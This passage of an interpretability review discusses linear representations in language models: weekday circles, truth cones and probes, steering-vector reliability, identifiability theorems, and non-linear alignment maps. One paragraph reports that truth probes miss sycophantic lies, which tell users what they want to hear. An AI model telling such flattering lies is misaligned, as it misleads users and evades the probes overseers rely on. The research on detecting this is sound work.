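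The points between the days are also unlikely to mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the train time that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so time of day seems to have its own direction.

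Even when a prompt was uncertain about the day, saying that a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than falling between the days. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle at constant speed in layer 2, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie on a circle. If so, seven functionals, one for each day, may describe the representation as well as an angle does. The researchers caution that part of the step pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names, and that a continuous variable such as colour might behave differently.

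### Several directions for truth

Work on factual truth suggests a different way in which one direction can be incomplete. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They then used gradient descent to find perpendicular vectors v₁, …, v_k with three properties. Adding a vector should turn the answer to a false statement into "Yes", removing its direction should turn the answer to a true statement into "No", and responses to unrelated instructions should change little. The cone consists of all sums

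λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero.

They drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often an intervention switched the answer. For cones of one to five dimensions, the rate was always 100 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and at least 97 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. In smaller models, cones with more dimensions worked less reliably. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 100 per cent with two dimensions but 27 per cent with five.

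The cone shows that one can change the answer along several perpendicular directions, but truth may still need only one coordinate, whereas a weekday needs two. Suppose both h₁ and h₂ are 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and a later neuron computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) and promotes "Yes". Removing either coordinate sets the neuron's output to 0, yet a functional on either one alone reads truth perfectly, so it would be wrong to call either direction *the* truth direction.

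The vectors may also represent the answer more than the truth of the statement. In this training objective, true statements are always paired with "Yes" and false ones with "No", so a vector that promotes "Yes" satisfies the first two conditions. Asking the model whether each statement is false would separate truth from the answer, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

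### Probes that fail on new data

A probe can be almost perfect on its training topic and reverse the labels on a new one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a statement with "not". A model might represent whether the things mentioned belong together, which is the product tp. "Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France belong together, so tp is 1. On affirmative statements tp equals t, so affirmative training data can't show which of the two a probe reads. On negated statements tp equals −t, so a probe that reads tp is wrong every time.

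*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern. Probes fitted to simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, probes fitted to the same affirmative facts also worked on the negated versions. A probe can therefore be accurate on its training topic even when its layer is too early to read truth from. Some earlier studies concluded that probes in general do not carry over to negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this and proposes that whether a probe carries over depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, which would make sense if only some models represent t itself.

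A truth probe can fail as badly on a new kind of falsehood as on statements with "not" added. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were fitted to. Probes for five types of truth also worked on one another's data, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe fitted to another form of lying, which the paper calls expectation-inverted, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Post-training may cause part of the problem, since the directions for sycophantic lying and for the other types were more alike in base models than in chat models.

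The best reply to these failures is the same paper's finding that a probe fitted to all the domains together did well on each of them. So there are directions that track truth across domains, but a narrow dataset doesn't single them out. This finding doesn't show how the probe would do on a domain outside the training mix.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes that there is no universal truth signal. Its probes for whether a model's answer is correct generally failed on new tasks, and sparse probes for different tasks gave non-zero weights to almost entirely different entries of the activation. Transfer was better between tasks with more overlap. The failed transfers are stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion than the lack of overlap, because two sparse probes can have nearly identical readings without sharing any entries. If two entries nearly always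 rise and fall together, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences between datasets can determine which one it keeps.

How well true and false statements separate also depends on the topic. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance, measured how quickly this separation deteriorates. Separation was generally better on topics where the model also did well on benchmarks, and it deteriorated faster on topics with especially long statements. A single average over topics would hide both patterns.

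The text before a question can move the activation even when the question is unchanged. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts from web pages that end in the name of a day and substituted each of the other six names. The preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days together. Activations for a given day typically scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, not far below the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Subtracting the average of the seven versions of each excerpt reduced the scatter to 0.23. A functional with a fixed threshold can therefore identify the wrong day in ordinary text even when its comparisons within one context are reliable.

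Long conversations are harder to handle because the model's answers may change along with the functional's reading. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studies a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. For robustness, it estimates the direction from both ordinary prompts and prompts that declare an "opposite day". The model answered 99 per cent of general factual questions correctly with no prior conversation and 12 per cent on opposite day. A conversation about chakras lowered its accuracy on questions about chakras from 78 per cent to zero but left it at 95 per cent on general facts.

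If a functional's reading for a false claim about chakras rises during such a conversation, the functional may have stopped measuring what it measured before, or it may still measure what the model treats as true in the conversation, which no longer matches the facts. Comparing the reading with the correct answers cannot distinguish these cases, but also comparing it with the model's own answers would help.

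### Disagreement within the training data

Steering vectors also work unevenly, and the examples used to build them partly explain why. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of questions about the behaviour and personality of assistants, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector v is the difference in means, which here equals the difference between the two answers' activations, averaged over all questions. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the differences for individual questions had higher cosine similarity with v. It was also more reliable where the positive and negative activations were further apart along v, relative to their spread.

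The mean difference can describe individual examples poorly. If every difference is scaled to length 1 and c is the average cosine between two of them, then with many examples the average cosine between a difference and the mean is √c. When c is 0.64, a typical difference has a cosine of 0.8 with the mean, so the mean describes most examples fairly well. When c is 0.04, the cosine is only 0.2. With enough examples, the mean can still be estimated precisely and may separate the classes on average, but it describes hardly any individual example. For some prompts the behaviour may even lie in the opposite direction, which fits earlier findings, cited by Braun, that steering can be counterproductive on some samples.

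Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but low agreement among the differences has other possible causes. Two answers to a question differ in more than the behaviour of interest, and this extra variation lowers the cosines even if the behaviour has one fixed direction. The results also come from comparing existing datasets, so some other property of a dataset could make its differences agree and its behaviour easy to steer. Low agreement is most useful as a warning that steering may fail, since one can compute it before steering.

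Braun also built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. So the success of one vector is no evidence that its direction is special.

### Which linear properties does the output determine?

The simplest reason a functional may not be unique is that activations do not vary in every direction. If r·h is the same for every activation h in a dataset, then the readings from w and w + r differ only by a constant on that dataset, however long r is. That difference can change when new text or an intervention moves the activation along r.

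A deeper version of the problem concerns different models. Two networks can assign the same probabilities to every next token and have different internal vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, ask which linear properties they must nevertheless share. Let h(x) be the final vector for text x. The probabilities fix every log-odds value (u_a − u_b)·h(x), so these values have to agree between the two models. If the vectors h(x) span the whole space, the differences between unembedding vectors do too, and both models have the same width, an earlier theorem says that

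h′(x) = A h(x)

for some invertible matrix A. Every functional on one model's final vector then has a counterpart on the other's with identical readings.

Marconato and colleagues drop the requirements about spanning and width and prove that two models have the same output distribution exactly when such an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that contribute to the log-odds. The remaining parts can be anything. Suppose the final vector has three entries and every difference between unembedding vectors is zero in the third. The third entry could store whether the text is in English in one model, the square of the text's length in another, and noise in a third, without changing the predictions. A probe for English that relies on this entry would work only in the first model.

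The title refers to properties that hold either in all models with a given distribution or in none. The main example involves a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?", added to a text s. Suppose that, in the directions that matter for the answer, the vector after the question is a linear function of the vector before it, plus a constant:

h(s followed by q) = A_q h(s) + a_q

The contrast between "yes" and "no" after the question then equals a functional on h(s) plus a constant. The functional's weights are A_qᵀ(u_yes − u_no), the pullback of the contrast through A_q. A linear probe can thus predict the model's answer before anyone asks the question. If the directions involved lie within the parts that contribute to the log-odds, then either every model with the same output distribution has such a probe or none does.

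This theorem does not show that any given question has this property, or why training would produce it. It also assumes identical distributions over the same vocabulary, but two separately trained models will meet this condition only approximately. Marconato and colleagues point out that real models seem more regular than the theorem requires. For instance, researchers often see parallel differences between related words when they plot the directions in which the vectors vary most. Large distortions in the unconstrained parts would hide this pattern, so the architecture or training probably keeps those distortions small.

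Training data may be part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who tried to predict the final vector for an object, such as a capital, from a middle-layer vector for its subject, such as a country. A linear map worked well for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, and poorly for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Nobody has yet established that frequency causes the linearity.

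The theorem guarantees nothing about middle layers. Suppose one network stores the truth of a statement as an entry t = ±1 in layer 10. Another stores tp and p, where p is also ±1, and its next MLP multiplies them to get t, since p² = 1. If everything after that is the same, the two networks give identical outputs on every text. The first has a functional for truth in layer 10, but the second doesn't, because no weighted sum of tp and p has the sign of t in all four cases. A probe's success in a middle layer of one model is therefore evidence about that model, and experiments are needed to find out whether other models share the property.

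### When readings interact

In the second network, a functional can also mislead about the computation even when it reads its variable perfectly. If the four combinations of tp and p are equally common, neither reading correlates with t, the truth of the statement, and a linear regression of t on both gives each a weight of zero. Changing either reading still reverses t, but the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and a list of separate contributions leaves out this dependence.

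*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with an obvious remedy, allowing non-linear maps between activations and variables. The paper starts from distributed alignment search but replaces its rotation of the activation space with an arbitrary invertible function φ. One applies φ to the activations from both runs, exchanges some entries of the results, and applies φ⁻¹ to map them back to activations. As before, an algorithm matches the network if these exchanges change the output as the algorithm predicts.

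They prove that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's variables.

The theorem holds because φ can act as a giant lookup table. An activation that retains everything about the input identifies that input, so φ can look up what the algorithm would have computed for it and write this value into the entries to be exchanged. After the exchange, φ⁻¹ can return whichever activation makes the later layers produce the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not imply that anyone could learn it from limited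 data.

Their experiments show that even maps of moderate size can match an algorithm to a model that does not implement it. They tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a reversible neural network of eight layers as φ, nearly all exchanges in the 410-million-parameter model had the predicted effect at every stage of training, including the start, when the weights were random. The model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. In smaller models with random weights, the match was perfect. A network that has learned nothing does not implement an algorithm for choosing names, so the match must have come from φ.

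This is a good reason to prefer linear readouts. A rotation cannot store a lookup table, so its success depends more on what the network has computed. In the same model, linear maps matched almost perfectly only after full training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task. Restricting the test to linear maps made it sensitive to learning, which it was not with the eight-layer map.

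But preferring linear maps assumes something about how networks store information, and the results depend on that assumption. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on four inputs to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). Linear maps located the two separate comparisons in the first two layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly in all three. The linear result suggests that the network had discarded or merged the comparisons by the third layer. The non-linear result could mean that the third layer stores them in a non-linear form, or that the maps reconstructed them. A high score alone cannot settle this, because non-linear maps also scored above 80 per cent on the first layer of networks with random weights.

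Linear maps can produce such artefacts too. Makelov and colleagues found that a single learned direction can have an effect even in an MLP with random weights. A linear map can also fail when the variable is present, as in the network that stores tp and p. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex φ may be, and they compare the problem to the unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be.

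One can try maps of several levels of complexity and repeat each test on a network with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with one or two layers matched the algorithm perfectly only later in training. The simplest map that succeeded therefore changed as the model learned, even though the most complex map's score stayed the same.
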